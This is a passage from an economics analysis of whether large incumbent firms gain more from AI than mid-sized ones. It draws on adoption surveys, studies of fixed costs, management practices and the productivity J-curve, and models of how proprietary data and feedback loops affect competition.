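As with the ICSB's figures, the trend depends on whether one looks at the difference or the ratio. Between the two UK government surveys, the difference in AI use between large firms and all firms stayed at 20 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 2.3 to 1.6. Ingham does not give the size cutoff for "larger" firms in the 2026 survey, so the comparison is approximate.

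The gap can also be measured in time. In early 2026, 32% of UK businesses used AI, slightly below the 36% of large ones that did so a year earlier. The average business was therefore a little over a year behind the large ones. Small firms in the ICSB's figures were further behind, since their 2025 rate was still well below the large firms' 2023 rate.

Bennett School (2026), a public policy school at the University of Cambridge, calls AI use among British firms a "two-speed race". In the ONS survey figures it cites, the share of firms with 250 or more employees using AI rose from under 20% in 2023 to 44% in 2025, while the share among firms with fewer than 50 reached only 26%. By June 2026, the share among the largest firms was 49%.

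Gaps of this kind often widen before they close, because new technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last firms adopt. If small firms follow the same path as large ones a year or two later, the percentage-point gap grows until large firms are as far above 50% as small firms are below it, then shrinks. On that assumption, the gap in the UK government surveys would peak when about 60% of large firms and 40% of all firms use AI, and it would be barely wider than it is now. Small firms may not follow the same path, however. In 2026, 38% of UK businesses still considered AI irrelevant to them, though that was down from 51% a year earlier.

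The clearest sign of a widening gap is in AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), McKinsey's annual survey, found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% the year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The gap grew from 5 percentage points to 18, and the ratio between the two shares rose from 1.2 to 1.8.

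A threshold of $1 billion is also more useful here than one of 250 employees, because it excludes many mid-sized firms. But McKinsey sells advice on AI, and its respondents judge for themselves what counts as scaling. An organisation with many departments also has more chances for at least one of them to be scaling AI. About 620 of the 1,719 respondents work at the larger organisations, so a 13-point rise in a year is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though they are not a random sample of large companies.

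## Fixed costs and organisational capacity

Even if large firms use AI more often than smaller ones, they may not gain more from it per dollar of sales. The argument that large incumbents will pull further ahead therefore also depends on its second premise, that this gain rises with firm size because some of the costs of AI are fixed.

### Which costs are fixed

A bank that trains a model to read loan applications pays for the training once, whether it handles ten thousand applications or ten million, but it pays for computing power on every application. Many other costs fall in between, because they grow with a firm's complexity and only loosely with its sales.

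| Cost | What it grows with |
|---|---|
| Training or adapting a model | Number of versions the firm trains |
| Connecting AI to existing software | Number of separate systems |
| Redesigning jobs and procedures | Number of different kinds of work |
| Writing rules, legal and security checks | Number of uses and of countries |
| Licences and staff training | Number of staff who use it |
| Suppliers' usage fees or computing power | Number of tasks |
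| Checking output and correcting mistakes | Number of tasks |

Size helps only with costs that grow more slowly than sales. A firm with twice the revenue rarely has twice as many kinds of work, so redesigning jobs probably costs it less per dollar of sales, but the saving is smaller than it is for training a model.

Fixed costs can also recur. In *More than just plug and play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note that a model performs worse as the data it handles drifts away from its training data, so firms have to keep monitoring and retraining it. They also cite research suggesting that ready-made AI tools still need a good deal of in-house customising.

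### Building or renting AI

Suppose a firm can either build its own AI for $5 million a year and save 2% of revenue, or rent AI for $0.2 million a year and save 1%. These figures are invented, and both savings are net of costs that grow with use.

Renting costs $0.2 million a year and saves 1% of revenue, so it pays for itself above $20 million of revenue. Building costs $5 million a year and saves 2%, so it pays for itself above $250 million. But a firm with $300 million of revenue would still gain more by renting, which would net it $2.8 million a year, compared with $1 million from building. Building becomes the better choice only above $480 million, where the additional 1% of revenue it saves exceeds its additional cost of $4.8 million.

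| Revenue | Net gain from renting (% of revenue) | Net gain from building (% of revenue) |
|---|---|---|
| $20m | 0 | −23 |
| $100m | 0.80 | −3.00 |
| $250m | 0.92 | 0 |
| $480m | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| $1bn | 0.98 | 1.50 |
| $10bn | 1.00 | 1.95 |

The size advantage is limited because the net gain can never exceed the saving rate of 2%. Going from $1 billion of revenue to $10 billion adds 0.45 percentage points to the gain, while going from $10 billion to $100 billion adds only 0.045 percentage points. Fixed costs of this kind can put a firm with $100 million of revenue well behind one with $1 billion, but they make little difference between firms that are both very large.

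For the two banks in Barr's index, the example gives Zions a net gain of 1.85% of revenue, which is 93% of JPMorgan Chase's rate of just under 2%. Barr's scale factor gives Zions 52% of JPMorgan's rate. Fixed costs alone would produce a gap that large if building cost about $33 million a year instead of $5 million, which isn't absurd for a bank's own AI platform.

But the ceiling applies to a given system, and a larger firm may be able to buy a better one. If a $100 million system saved 3% of revenue, its net savings would exceed those of the $5 million system for firms with revenue above $9.5 billion. A firm with $100 billion of revenue would then gain 2.9%, while one with $5 billion would gain at most 1.9%. So the advantage of size keeps growing as long as there is always a more expensive system that saves noticeably more. The advantage also depends on how much worse rented AI is than the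 best a firm can build.

*AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* (Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, 2026) surveyed nearly 700 small and medium-sized British firms early in 2026. Over half used AI, up from around a third in 2025, and most relied on widely available tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot. Around one in ten had a bespoke system. Many of these firms are probably far below the example's $250 million threshold, so for some of them building a system must cost much less than $5 million.

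### Software and firm size before AI

Hardly any data exist on what firms of different sizes spend on AI, but the record of spending on older information technology (IT) is longer. If software were simply a fixed cost, large firms would spend a smaller share of their budgets on it than small firms do.

Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, found the opposite in France, using company accounts and a survey of software investment covering 1995 to 2007. In a 2020 draft of the study, a firm with twice the sales of another in its industry had about 23% more software per euro of total cost. The pattern was about as strong among firms with 1,000 or more employees as among those with fewer than 50, whereas the build-or-rent example suggests it would weaken among the largest firms.

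Lashkari and his co-authors attribute this to the need for coordination. A firm with one warehouse can keep track of its stock by talking to the staff, but a firm with two hundred needs software, and it gains more from each improvement in that software. They also estimate that firms cannot easily swap IT for other inputs, since a 10% fall in the price of IT relative to labour and machines raises its use relative to those inputs by only about 2%.

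On this account, cheaper IT helps large firms most. In the draft's simulation, the 63% fall in the relative price of IT raises the top 1% of firms' share of industry sales by 5.4 percentage points, but by only 3.0 points if IT is equally useful at every firm size. The actual rise between 1990 and 2007 was 8.1 points. The draft concludes that falling IT prices explain about half of the rise in French concentration.

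If AI works the same way, a falling price for rented AI would not remove the advantage of size, because large firms would still have more work to coordinate. Mid-sized firms would find this disadvantage harder to overcome than fixed costs. The argument probably fits some uses of AI better than others. Software that schedules deliveries across depots is worth more to a firm with forty depots than to a firm with two, but a chatbot that drafts letters saves about the same time per letter in any firm.

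*Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, which uses US Census data on about 5,000 firms, proposes a related mechanism. IT lets a firm copy the routines of its most efficient site to all its others, so a retailer with 500 shops can reuse an improvement 499 times. Greater IT investment was associated with higher sales and more concentrated markets, but had smaller and less certain effects on employment.

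De Ridder (2024), in *Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy*, puts more weight on fixed costs. The paper is about intangible inputs, meaning production inputs with no physical form, such as software. Firms pay to develop and maintain software, but using it to produce more adds almost no cost.

Company accounts do not separate fixed costs from other costs, so De Ridder infers them from the gap between a firm's markup and its profit. If a product sells for $120 and one more unit costs $100 to make, the firm earns $20 on each sale before fixed costs, or 16.7% of the price. If its overall profit is 6.7% of sales, fixed costs must account for the other 10%.

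By this measure, fixed costs rose from 13% to 23% of total costs at listed US firms between 1979 and 2015, and from about 9% to 14% at French firms between 1994 and 2016. Higher software spending was associated with higher fixed costs in every version of the test, but the link was small. Doubling software spending relative to revenue was associated with fixed costs 1–7% higher in the US and 2–9% higher in France. The low end of each range comes from following the same firm over time.

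These studies support the premise for earlier software, but their data end between 2007 and 2016, before generative AI was on sale. In De Ridder's model, moreover, the advantage precedes size. Some firms are better at using software, so they can produce more cheaply, undercut their rivals and grow large.

### Organisational capital and the J-curve

When two firms get different results from the same software, the reason is often organisational capital, meaning the management practices, routines and skills that let a firm make use of a technology. For example, a distributor that doesn't regularly measure late deliveries may pay for an AI scheduler for years without knowing whether it works.

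Building organisational capital takes time and money before it yields anything. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that productivity can therefore fall when firms first adopt a major new technology and rise only later. Suppose a firm has 100 people who make 100 units a day. If five of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI, output drops to 95 units a day and output per person falls by 5%. If the new process then allows all 100 to make 110 units a day, productivity ends up 10% above where it started. Plotted over time, productivity follows a J-shaped curve.

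Some of the dip comes from how output is measured. The five people produced a better way of working, but the firm's accounts record their wages and not that improvement.

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, tested for the productivity J-curve in US manufacturing, using Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021. They studied AI with industrial applications, not office chatbots. Factories that adopted it lost productivity and profit in the short run. They also held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and shed workers. McElheran and colleagues take these changes as a sign that the dip reflected real adjustment costs, not just mismeasurement.

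The losses fell mainly on older businesses. About a third of the loss at older factories came from abandoning structured ways of managing production, according to *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. Losses were smaller at firms with growth-oriented strategies and at factories that benefited from AI elsewhere in the same company. Only companies with several factories can benefit in this last way, which favours larger firms.

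Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 grew faster later on, provided they survived, but a firm deciding whether to adopt does not know if it will survive. A company with large cash reserves can get through two bad years that might force a smaller one to stop halfway. Size could therefore matter during the dip after adoption even if every firm's losses were the same share of its sales.

*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (Rice and Guerrini, 2026) is one of the few studies to test mid-sized companies separately from the largest. Rice and Guerrini used a language model to search a panel of 13,331 listed firms around the world for companies that discussed their own use of AI in calls with investors. They matched 1,296 adopters with similar companies that had not adopted AI. Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, adopters' revenue grew roughly 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly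 than that of their matches, but the gap has since closed.

| Effect of adopting AI | Smallest third by assets | Middle third | Largest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue growth (points) | −0.2 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| Annual employment growth (points) | −0.7 | −1.9 | −0.5 |
| Debt as a share of assets (points) | +0.1 | +2.9 | −0.6 |

In the middle third, all three effects are statistically significant. In the largest third, only the loss of revenue growth is significant, and in the smallest third none of the effects are. Rice and Guerrini read this as evidence that large firms can absorb the adjustment without cutting staff, while mid-sized firms do make cuts.

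The results look worst for firms in the middle of the size range, while the smallest firms show no clear loss, which doesn't support a simple rule that bigger is better. However, the smallest group includes only 281 adopters, so the analysis could have missed a moderate loss. The table also covers the whole period, including the years after ChatGPT, when average results improved. The smallest firms are small for listed companies, so many may be mid-sized by other standards.

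### Management practices and AI adoption

Coyle and colleagues asked whether well-managed firms are more likely to adopt AI. They used a British government survey that scores firms from 0 to 1 on how they solve problems, track performance, set targets, and promote and train staff. They compared the 2020 scores of 1,292 firms with those firms' use of AI in 2023.

A firm whose score was one standard deviation (0.16) higher was about 4 percentage points more likely to use AI three years later. Around a third of the firms in the comparison did so. The estimate controls for a firm's industry, region, age, productivity and size. The practices that mattered most were setting targets and tracking key performance indicators, such as the share of orders that arrive on time.

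The management score didn't predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment. Coyle and colleagues argue that this makes it less likely that well-managed firms just buy more of everything. Another explanation they give is that AI was new in 2023 and the other technologies were not. Three-quarters of firms already used cloud computing, for instance, so there was less room for good management to make a difference.

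The study has important limits for the argument about size. It controls for size in five bands, and the top band is 250 or more employees, as in the Census Bureau's survey. It excludes financial services, and therefore Barr's main example. Management score, size, industry, age and region together explain only about 2% of the variation in AI adoption among firms. The survey also does not distinguish firms that used AI from those that had only tested it. Good management seems to lead firms to try AI, but the survey cannot show that it improves their results.

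### Old systems and slow decisions

A common objection to the argument for large incumbents is that size also brings old computer systems and slow decisions. If a $10 billion firm has ten times as many systems to connect as a $1 billion firm, building its own AI in the example might cost $50 million instead of $5 million. Its net gain would then be 1.5% of revenue, the same as the smaller firm's.

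The factory data give this reply some support. Kristina McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "requires systemic change" and that this causes friction, "particularly for established firms". *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of about 28,500 US factories, 22.8% of which used any AI in 2021. Factories using AI were more likely to have cloud computing and predictive software. Older systems running on a factory's own computers were not associated with AI use in the same way, so past spending on IT does not always give a factory a head start.

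Slow decisions may also hold back AI adoption. Among the British firms with several sites, Coyle and colleagues found that those where only headquarters could approve new products were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI, perhaps because staff close to the work are better at spotting where it would help. The researchers caution that the link may not be causal, and that other studies suggest central control can help later, when a firm puts a new technology into practice.

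But this reply concerns age and structure, which are not the same as size. A mid-sized manufacturer founded in 1950 also has old systems, and fewer engineers to replace them. Young firms are best placed to avoid the problem, and they are usually small. Large firms still adopt AI more often than others in all the official surveys, so whatever slows them down has not cancelled their lead in adoption.

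### Size or management quality

Larger firms tend to be better managed, and a transformation programme can change a firm's management but not its size. The evidence suggests that both matter. In the survey of US factories, size and structured management each predicted AI use. In the British data, management still mattered among firms of roughly similar size.

It is hard to say how much of the gap in AI use between large and mid-sized firms better management could close. Coyle and colleagues, in a September 2026 presentation, report that 44.4% of British firms with 250 or more employees used AI in 2025, compared with 38.2% of those with 100–249 and 35.6% of those with 50–99. If the link they found between management and adoption were causal and applied to this gap, firms with 100–249 employees would need to raise their management scores by about one and a half standard deviations to match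 the largest group, roughly a move from the middle of the distribution into the top tenth. This suggests that a modest improvement in management would close only part of the gap, but the calculation is rough because it combines two surveys and different years.

The direction of cause between size and good management is also uncertain, and it may run both ways. Large firms can afford specialist managers, and well-managed firms tend to grow. De Ridder cites research which found that European workplaces got more out of IT after American companies bought them. The workplaces did not have to grow first, which suggests that management made the difference. But they had also joined a multinational, so the research doesn't fully rule out size.

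In the build-or-rent example, a programme has little effect on a firm's revenue, but it can change what building costs and how much it saves. If a firm with $300 million of revenue cuts the cost of building from $5 million to $3 million, building beats renting at revenues above $280 million, so the firm is large enough to build. If its programme goes badly and the cost rises to $8 million, the threshold rises to $780 million, and even a firm more than twice its size would do better to rent.

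## How much a firm's own data is worth

A well-run programme can lower the cost of AI and raise what it saves, but it can't give a firm records of customers it never had. The third premise of the argument for large incumbents is that a firm's own data improves its AI and that large firms have more data. Both statements are usually true. The effect on the gap between firms depends on how much better the AI gets with ten or fifty times as many records, and that depends heavily on the kind of record and what the firm uses it for.

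### Nonrivalry and excludability

Data is what economists call a nonrival good. Any number of branches, analysts or companies can train models on the same million loan records at once without leaving less for the others, whereas two depots can't use the same delivery van at the same time. Data is also excludable, since its holder can encrypt it and refuse access.

Any lasting advantage that large firms get from their data comes from excludability, the ability to keep others from using it. Nonrivalry alone does not favour them, because one firm's use of data doesn't prevent another's. When JPMorgan Chase trains a fraud model on its payment records, the same records could still train a model at Zions. Zions can fall behind only if JPMorgan keeps them to itself.

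Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, model an economy in which every sale produces a piece of data, and data makes firms more productive. All firms gain if they can learn from one another's customers. For example, hospitals could train software to recognise skin cancer on images from every patient in the country instead of each using only its own patients' images. But a firm that sells its data makes itself easier for a competitor to replace, so firms in the model hold most of their data back.

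In an illustrative calculation from a 2019 draft by Jones and Tonetti, firms that own their data sell 13% of it to others, although selling 56% would be best for society even after allowing for privacy. The shortfall costs the economy the equivalent of about 7% of consumption.

That is an estimate of what society gains when many firms use the same data. It does not show that the largest holder of data must win. All the firms in the model are the same size and benefit equally from data, so none can pull ahead. The draft mostly leaves the question of whether data is a barrier to entry for future research, but it points out that the firms would like to merge into a single company, because that company could use everyone's records at once.

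A bank that offers mortgages, cards and current accounts can use one customer history in all three. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* describes how usage in one market produces data that improves a company's products in another, which lets generalists challenge specialists. Alibaba and Tencent, two Chinese technology groups, use data from shopping and social apps to predict who will repay a loan. Their advantage comes from the breadth of their businesses, which often goes with size but is not the same thing.

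Using the same records for more decisions does not necessarily raise the gain per dollar of sales. If a better credit model saves 10 cents on every $100 lent, a bank that lends twice as much saves twice as much money, but still 10 cents per $100. A large bank gains more per dollar only if it spreads the cost of collecting and storing data over more loans, or if its extra records make the model more accurate. Data collection is another fixed cost, so the premise about data depends mainly on whether extra records improve accuracy.

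### Diminishing returns to more records

Consider a lender that predicts loan losses with a model fitted to n past records. If the model has k parameters (the numbers it learns from the records), its average squared forecast error is approximately proportional to 1 + k/n. The 1 represents error that no quantity of such records can remove, such as the error from a borrower falling ill next year. The k/n is the extra error from estimating the parameters from a limited sample. The formula suits simple statistical models with many more records than parameters.

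With 1,000 parameters, the results are:

| Records | Relative error variance | Cut from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.1 | |
| 100,000 | 1.01 | 8.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.001 | 0.9% |
| 10,000,000 | 1.0001 | 0.09% |

If a regional bank has 100,000 usable loan records and a national bank has 5 million, the national bank's error variance is only about 1% lower.

The national bank could use a larger model, though, because more records can support more parameters. A larger model may pick up patterns that a small one misses. Suppose a model with 10,000 parameters lowers the unpredictable part from 1 to 0.9. With 100,000 records, its error variance is 0.99, only 2% better than the small model's 1.01. With a million records, it is 0.909. The tenfold increase in records cuts the larger model's error variance by 8%, compared with 1% for the small model.

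Research on image recognition suggests that the gains from more data can continue even when datasets are very large. Jones and Tonetti's draft uses results from researchers at Google and Facebook, some of whom trained models on up to 300 million images. On average, each doubling of the images cut the error rate by 5–6%, and the Google results showed no sign of levelling off. The draft cites estimates for speech recognition, translation and image classification that imply a cut of 5% to 22% per doubling. At the average rate for images, a firm with fifty times as much data would have an error rate about 27% lower.

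A fiftyfold lead in data could therefore reduce error by 1% or by 27%. The two figures measure error differently, but they probably differ mainly because the data are of different kinds. A photograph of a dog contains nearly everything needed to label it, so most mistakes come from flaws in the model that more training can remove. More training removes fewer of the mistakes in predicting whether a borrower will repay, because a loan application can't show what will happen to the borrower later. Many of the records that ordinary firms hold, such as payments, orders and claims, are probably more like loan applications. Recorded calls, scanned contracts and photographs of damaged cars are more like the photograph of a dog, but a firm that works with them can often start from a supplier's ready-trained model.

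Even the image results show diminishing returns in one sense. Doubling the number of images from 10 million to 20 million cuts the error rate by the same percentage as doubling it from 300 million to 600 million, but the second doubling takes thirty times as many extra images.

Converting accuracy into output is harder still. Jones and Tonetti do not know how much a lower error rate raises productivity, so they start from a "casual guess" that data accounts for no more than 5% of national income. Their formula then implies that a firm with ten times as much data gets 15% more output from the same workers, or between 7% and 32% more across the range they consider plausible. These figures would support a sizeable advantage for large firms, but they rest on assumptions, not measurements.

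The formula also assumes that the gains from data never level off. The economists Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp instead treat data as information that reduces forecast errors. As Jones and Tonetti acknowledge, this suggests that the returns to data have a limit, because forecast errors can't fall below zero. A firm that already predicts its sales almost as well as possible would gain little from another firm's data.

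### Amazon's sales forecasts

Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance*, tested these ideas on private sales data from Amazon. They measured how the accuracy of sales forecasts changed as the number of products grew and as each product spent longer on sale. In theory, one part of the error shrinks with the square root of the number of products and another with the square root of time, so a firm needs four times as much data to halve either part.

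Forecasts improved as Amazon gathered a longer sales history for a product. Adding more products made essentially no difference.

A firm of any size can build a longer sales history by waiting. A mid-sized retailer that has sold the same garden hose for four years has as many weeks of sales figures for it as a giant that began selling it at the same time. Under the square-root rule, going from one year of history to four halves the part of the error that depends on time. Halving it again would take until year sixteen, and by then the early figures would describe prices and shoppers that had changed. If the Amazon result holds elsewhere, a large catalogue gives a retailer much less of a data advantage than it appears to.

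Bajari and colleagues, however, compared Amazon's forecasts with one another, not with a smaller retailer's. Adding products may not have improved the forecasts because Amazon already had so many. Amazon also sells more of each product every week, a kind of scale that neither of the two directions isolates. A shop that sells four hoses in an average week will often sell two or six by chance, and no amount of past data would let it predict which. At a retailer that sells 400 a week, these variations largely cancel out, so it needs less spare stock for each hose it sells. This advantage of size comes from the retailer's sales volume, not its data.

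### Rare events

More data stays valuable longest for events so rare that even a large firm sees few of them. Suppose a type of fraud occurs once in every million payments. A bank that handles 10 million payments a year sees ten cases, and one that handles a billion sees a thousand. If a model needs to estimate only five parameters to recognise this fraud, the formula gives a relative error variance of 1.5 for the smaller bank and 1.005 for the larger one, which is a third lower. If the fraud were a hundred times rarer, the larger bank would see only ten cases, and doubling its payments would cut its error variance by 17%. The formula is crude with so few cases, but it shows why a bank with billions of records can still have too few of the kind it needs.

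Unusual loans raise the same problem. A regional bank with 5,000 business loans and a 1% annual default rate has 50 defaults a year to learn from. Across 20 industries, that is two or three each, too few to tell whether an industry is risky or the bank was unlucky. A bank fifty times its size would have about 125 per industry.

The value of data on rare situations depends on how serious the mistakes are without it. Hagiu and Wright, in *Is knowledge power?*, call these situations edge cases and argue that a firm should judge data by what it adds for users, not by technical accuracy. A film service can ignore the occasional viewer with odd tastes. A driver-assistance system might reach 90% accuracy after a moderate amount of driving and need far more to reach 99%, but those last few points determine whether it is safe to use. In ordinary firms, the most likely equivalents are fraud detection,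 insurance for unusual risks and the prediction of equipment failures, because a single missed case can be expensive.

A firm's data helps more when it covers more relevant cases, and revenue measures that number only loosely. An insurer that specialises in fishing boats may have handled more sunken trawlers than a national insurer ten times its size. Barr's index uses revenue as a proxy for data, so it would score such a specialist too low. The premise therefore fits best when a large firm and a smaller one serve the same broad mix of customers.

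### When a data feedback loop compounds

In the data feedback loop that Zeytoon-Nejad describes, the leader's larger archive also grows faster than its rivals'. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) examines when such a loop protects an incumbent.

Firms can learn from customer data in two ways. In across-user learning, data from one customer improves the product for others, as when Google Maps uses one driver's speed to warn the rest about traffic. In within-user learning, the product improves only for the customer who supplied the data, as when a thermostat learns a household's habits. Within-user learning makes existing customers less likely to leave, because a new supplier would have to start again, but it doesn't help to win new ones. A bank's fraud model learns across users, while an assistant that gets to know one client's spending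 is an example of within-user learning. A firm is best protected from competitors when it learns in both ways.

In the 2020 draft of their model, two firms compete on price for the same customers in every period. More data raises what customers will pay for a firm's product, up to a ceiling. The firm that wins the customers in one period also gets their data, which helps it win them in the next. If the firms have the same products and learning abilities, the one that starts with more data keeps winning unless both have reached the ceiling.

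A firm with less data can still win if it learns faster or can keep learning for longer. Suppose data has made the incumbent's product worth an extra $10 a year to each customer and can't add any more. A challenger starts with no data but has a better algorithm, which raises its product's yearly value to each customer by $4 after each year of serving them, up to a total of $16. If both firms value a dollar next year at 90 cents today, the challenger's improvements are worth the same as a constant $12.38 a year, so it takes the market. It has to sell at a loss for the first three years, while its data adds less value than the incumbent's. If they value next year's dollar at only 70 cents, the improvements are worth $7.09 a year and the incumbent wins.

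For a mid-sized firm, the second case may be more realistic. The model assumes that a challenger can always fund its early losses, but a smaller firm may find it harder to borrow, or its owners may want quicker returns. Its disadvantage would then come from limited funding, even if its algorithm were better.

In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright list the conditions under which data gives a lasting advantage. The data must add a lot to what customers get, keep its value over time and have few substitutes. What the firm learns must also be hard to copy. People choose televisions for picture quality and screen size, so a manufacturer gains little from learning their viewing habits. Smart thermostats learn a household's preferences quickly, which helps explain why Nest, the first company to make them, now has strong competitors.

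The condition about copying seems to favour the kind of AI that large incumbents use internally. Competitors can see a new feature in an app and imitate it, but they can't see how an insurer assigns its claims to staff. But this secrecy also weakens the loop, because customers will move to the insurer only if the improvement leads to quicker settlements or lower premiums.

Even when extra sales bring a firm extra data that raises its output, the gain may be small. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, a firm that learns only from its own customers and takes on 10% more workers produces 10.7% more. The workers add 10 percentage points, and all the later rounds of extra sales and data together add 0.7. For this loop to pull a leader further ahead of its rivals, each extra customer's data would have to improve the product enough to attract roughly another customer. If Farboodi and Veldkamp are right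 that data works by reducing forecast errors, that gets harder as the forecasts improve.

### When an entrant overtakes a data-rich incumbent

*When does quality beat data?* (Halaburda, Markovich and Yehezkel, 2026) models a contest between an incumbent that starts with a store of data and an entrant that starts with a better product. Both services are free, like search engines and many chatbots, so neither firm can compete on price. Users have different tastes, so the two firms can share the market.

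The entrant gains market share in every period if

β < (v − 1)/D₀ + θ(1 − γ).

Here β is how much users benefit from each unit of data, v − 1 is the entrant's lead in quality, D₀ is the incumbent's initial store of data, θ is the strength of users' preferences for one service over the other, and γ is the fraction of the data's value that carries over to the next period. If β is above the threshold, the incumbent gains share in every period instead.

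With one set of values that Halaburda and colleagues use for illustration (v = 1.1, D₀ = 0.5, θ = 1 and γ = 0.5), the threshold is 0.7. Their equations then give the entrant these market shares:

| Benefit from data (β) | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 43.8% | 48.4% | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| 0.70 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 0.75 | 32.5% | 25.0% | 10.0% | 0% |

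In the top row, the incumbent starts with more than half the market but is already losing share. A small rise in the value of data, from 0.60 to 0.75, reverses the outcome, so current market share is a poor guide to whether data protects a leader.

How long data keeps its value matters just as much. If data keeps 80% of its value each period instead of 50%, the threshold drops from 0.7 to 0.4, and the incumbent wins over a much wider range. Stronger preferences raise the threshold, which helps an entrant that offers something distinctive.

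If a mid-sized firm's product is only as good as the incumbent's, the model's equations imply that the incumbent's head start fades when β is below θ(1 − γ), and each firm ends up with half the market. When β is above that level, the head start grows until the incumbent has the whole market.

In Hagiu and Wright's model, an increase in the value of new data can weaken the incumbent, because the entrant catches up faster. Halaburda and colleagues find that it strengthens the incumbent, and attribute the difference partly to their assumption that users have different tastes. In Hagiu and Wright's model, all customers choose the same firm. Insurance and retailing look more like the market with varied tastes, but firms in those industries charge for what they sell, so a challenger could also compete on price. Neither model, therefore, shows that data must favour a large incumbent in industries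 like these.

### Old records and fresh feedback

A firm's stock of data, such as twenty years of loan files, reflects its past size. Its flow of new data, such as the outcomes of the decisions its AI makes this week, depends on how many customers it has now and whether it records what happened to them.

A very large stock of data can lack the records that a new use requires. Hagiu and Wright give the example of x.ai, a start-up whose AI agent arranged meetings by email. Google had vast amounts of email and calendar data, but x.ai's founder, Dennis Mortensen, argued that none of it was useful for this because it contained no examples of people negotiating with an AI agent. The start-up had to collect those examples by running its agent. An insurer that wants AI to discuss claims with customers may be in the same position, since its old files record what it paid but not how customers respond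 to a machine.

Large firms still have more customers, so they collect fresh feedback faster. This advantage is larger when data goes out of date more quickly. Suppose one firm handles 20,000 AI-assisted cases a day and another handles 1,000, and both use a model with 1,000 parameters. If records stay useful for 50 days, the firms have 1 million and 50,000 current records, and the formula puts the larger firm's error variance 2% below the smaller one's. If records stay useful for only five days, the firms have 100,000 and 5,000, and the gap is 16%.

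This result seems to conflict with Halaburda and colleagues' model, in which data that ages quickly helps the entrant. Quick ageing destroys the value of an old archive but makes current customers more important. It therefore helps a challenger that can win many customers soon, and hurts a mid-sized firm that stays mid-sized. Card fraud may be an example, because criminals change their methods once banks learn to recognise them.

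Ribera Martínez (2026) argues in *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets* that such ageing, known as model drift, is one reason markets for products built on AI models work differently from those for older digital platforms. Another is that it can be hard to learn from users. The link someone chooses in a web search is a simple sign of which result was useful, but a long conversation with a chatbot is much harder to interpret.

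*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, June 2025) found that data feedback loops were much weaker in generative AI than in search or social media, but warned that they could strengthen again as applications come to rely on proprietary data. Three of the four researchers had advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases. Most of their evidence concerns companies that make AI models, so it is only indirect evidence about a bank or a distributor that uses them.

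For firms of that kind, feedback is useful only if someone records it. A bank that blocks a suspicious payment needs to know later whether the payment was fraudulent, and an insurer needs to know which of the AI's decisions its staff overruled and why. A mid-sized insurer that records every such correction collects as much feedback as an insurer 50 times its size that records one in 50.

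## Whether rivals can obtain equivalent data

A large bank's archive gives it a lasting lead only if smaller banks can't get equivalent data, meaning data that works about as well. This is the fourth premise of the argument for large incumbents. Several kinds of data might let a regional bank catch about as much fraud as JPMorgan Chase without access to JPMorgan's payment records.

### Ways to get data

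A firm that lacks data can generate it, buy it, pool it with others, use a substitute or claim a legal right to it.

| Route | Example | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | A retailer records every forecast its staff overrule | Takes time, and few customers produce few records |
| Buy | A lender buys credit histories | Owners may not sell the most useful records |
| Pool | Several banks combine their fraud cases | The partners may be competitors |
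| Substitute | An insurer adapts a ready-trained model to read photographs of damaged cars | Works badly when cases are peculiar to the firm |
| Claim by law | A customer tells a bank to send an account history to another lender | The law covers only some kinds of data |

Because data doesn't wear out with use, its owner can sell the same records many times. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) reports that Reddit made $60 million deals with both OpenAI and Google for its users' posts. But a price that is the same for everyone is another fixed cost, so it is hardest on smaller buyers.

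Smaller firms can make up for much of their missing scale by pooling data. In the earlier example, a fraud is so rare that a bank handling 10 million payments a year sees ten cases. Ten such banks pooling their data would have 100. With a five-parameter model, this would cut each bank's relative error variance from 1.5 to 1.05, compared with 1.005 for a bank with a billion payments of its own. The pool would close about nine-tenths of the gap with the larger bank, provided that its members record fraud in the same way and criminals target their customers in similar ways.

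### Whether data is a barrier to entry

Economists and lawyers disagree about whether data is a "barrier to entry", something that keeps new competitors out of a market. Their debate is mostly about companies that build AI models, though some of the reasoning also applies to firms that use those models.

Radsch argues that studying one dataset at a time understates the advantage of the biggest technology companies. These companies combine data from their own users with licensed data, public web content and AI-generated synthetic data. They also decide who else may use the data they hold, and they collect more whenever people use their products. Google, for example, trains AI on YouTube videos but has told other companies that doing so breaks YouTube's terms of service. A rival that finds a substitute for one kind of data still lacks the combination. Radsch supports this argument with examples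 but does not estimate how much the combination is worth.

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor at Oxford, argues in an essay for the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2025) that governments should require companies to give others access to data. He argues that breaking up a dominant platform would only let another take its place, because the firm with the most data would still win, and that legal ownership of data would leave small firms negotiating one licence after another. His main precedent is a 1950s antitrust settlement that made AT&T let other US firms use its transistor patents for free, which helped to start Silicon Valley. He also cites surveys in which at least 80% of the data organisations collect goes unused, so many conventional companies could start with data they already have.

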